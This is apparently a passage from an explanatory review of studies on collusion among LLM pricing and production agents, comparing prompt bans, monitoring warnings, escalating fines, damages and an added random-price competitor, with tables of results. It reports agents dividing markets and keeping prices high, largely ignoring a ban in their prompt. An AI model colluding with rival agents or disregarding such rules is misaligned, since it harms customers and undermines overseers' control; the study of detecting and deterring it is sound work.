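- Their outputs of a product stay unusually similar for several rounds.
- One firm makes most of a product.
- A firm makes mostly one product.

A firm first receives a warning, with no fine. If signs of collusion persist, it pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. The last resort is suspension, which stops the firm's production for a period such as five rounds. Two clean rounds earn a firm a credit that lowers its fine by one level, and warnings eventually expire. Before every round, each agent reads its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to regain good standing.

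The fines are meant to make collusion unprofitable. If $\Delta\pi$ is what a firm gains from collusion, $p$ is its chance of being caught and $S$ is what it then expects to lose, the condition is

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi .$$

In Lin and colleagues' market, a firm's profit rises by 356, from 1,444 to 1,800, when the firms divide the products perfectly. A fine of 35% of that profit comes to 630, so it deters a firm that expects to be fined at least 56% of the time. If the fine is 100% of the profit, an expected chance of 20% is enough to deter the firm.

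The researchers compared the graph against two alternatives, no rules and a ban in the prompt. The ban prohibited coordinating output, dividing markets and restricting production. The firms were also told that someone might be monitoring them, but there were no penalties for breaking the ban. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs, with 90 runs for each arrangement. Scores for market division run from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

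| Measure | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban had almost no effect overall, and GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with the ban in place. The graph lowered the score for every model and pair. The software intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so most firms changed their behavior only after a sanction or the threat of one.

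The evidence that customers benefited is less direct, because the score measures specialization and concentration, not prices. In Lin and colleagues' market, if both firms made 30 units of each product, customers would pay the monopoly price of 70 and each firm would earn 1,500, more than it would by competing. The score would be 0, although the sign for similar outputs might trigger the software. The earlier outcome of 80 and 5 units would score 4, even though its price was below the competitive price. Total profit fell by 16% under the graph, but the fines may account for part of that.

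Unlike the ban, the graph also gave agents regular feedback and instructions to diversify. Testing it with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

In September, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three countermeasures in Fish and colleagues' market. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, which colluded less than GPT-4 had. Without any countermeasure, only the first of the two prompts raised average prices above the competitive level. The table shows the results for that prompt.

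| Countermeasure | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages for overcharging | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Competitor with random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The damages grew as a firm kept its price above the competitive level. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula, which suggests that a penalty can work even when agents don't know its rule. The third seller drew its prices at random around 1.47. Adding this seller was the most effective measure, but it also took customers from the other two, so the effect combines ordinary competition with any disruption of their coordination.

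Garra's warning helped somewhat, but the ban in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment did almost nothing. These results don't clearly conflict, because the models and markets differed and there were only seven runs per prompt for each countermeasure. In both studies, changing agents' profits worked better than words alone.

The two kinds of penalty require different information. To charge damages, a regulator must know the competitive price, which depends on demand and on the sellers' private costs. The governance graph sets each fine as a share of the firm's own profit. It detects coordination from the firms' output, so it can misclassify efficient specialization as collusion.

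### Teams and cartels

Agents' willingness to cooperate helps them work as a team, but it can harm a buyer when they compete for a job. Repeated interaction sharply increased cooperation in CoopEval, and it also gives rival sellers a chance to keep prices high.

Whether agents should be allowed to communicate depends on whether their work fits together or one could replace the other. If the retailer's patch writer and tester share notes, the retailer may get a better patch. But if three testers with costs of $4, $6 and $12 compete in a second-price auction and the $6 tester stays out, the winner is paid $12 instead of $6 for the same tests. A platform could therefore let agents communicate once they have been hired for different steps, but prevent rival testers from seeing each other's bids and identities. The platform would still need to keep those records to check for suspicious patterns.

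A maximum price also limits the damage. If the retailer refuses to pay more than 7 dollars, the ring can raise the price by only 1 dollar. The platform's own model could serve the same purpose by offering to do the tests for 7 dollars.

Controls on communication don't help if one owner enters both of the cheaper testers under different names, because that owner can withdraw the tester with a cost of 6 without messaging anyone.
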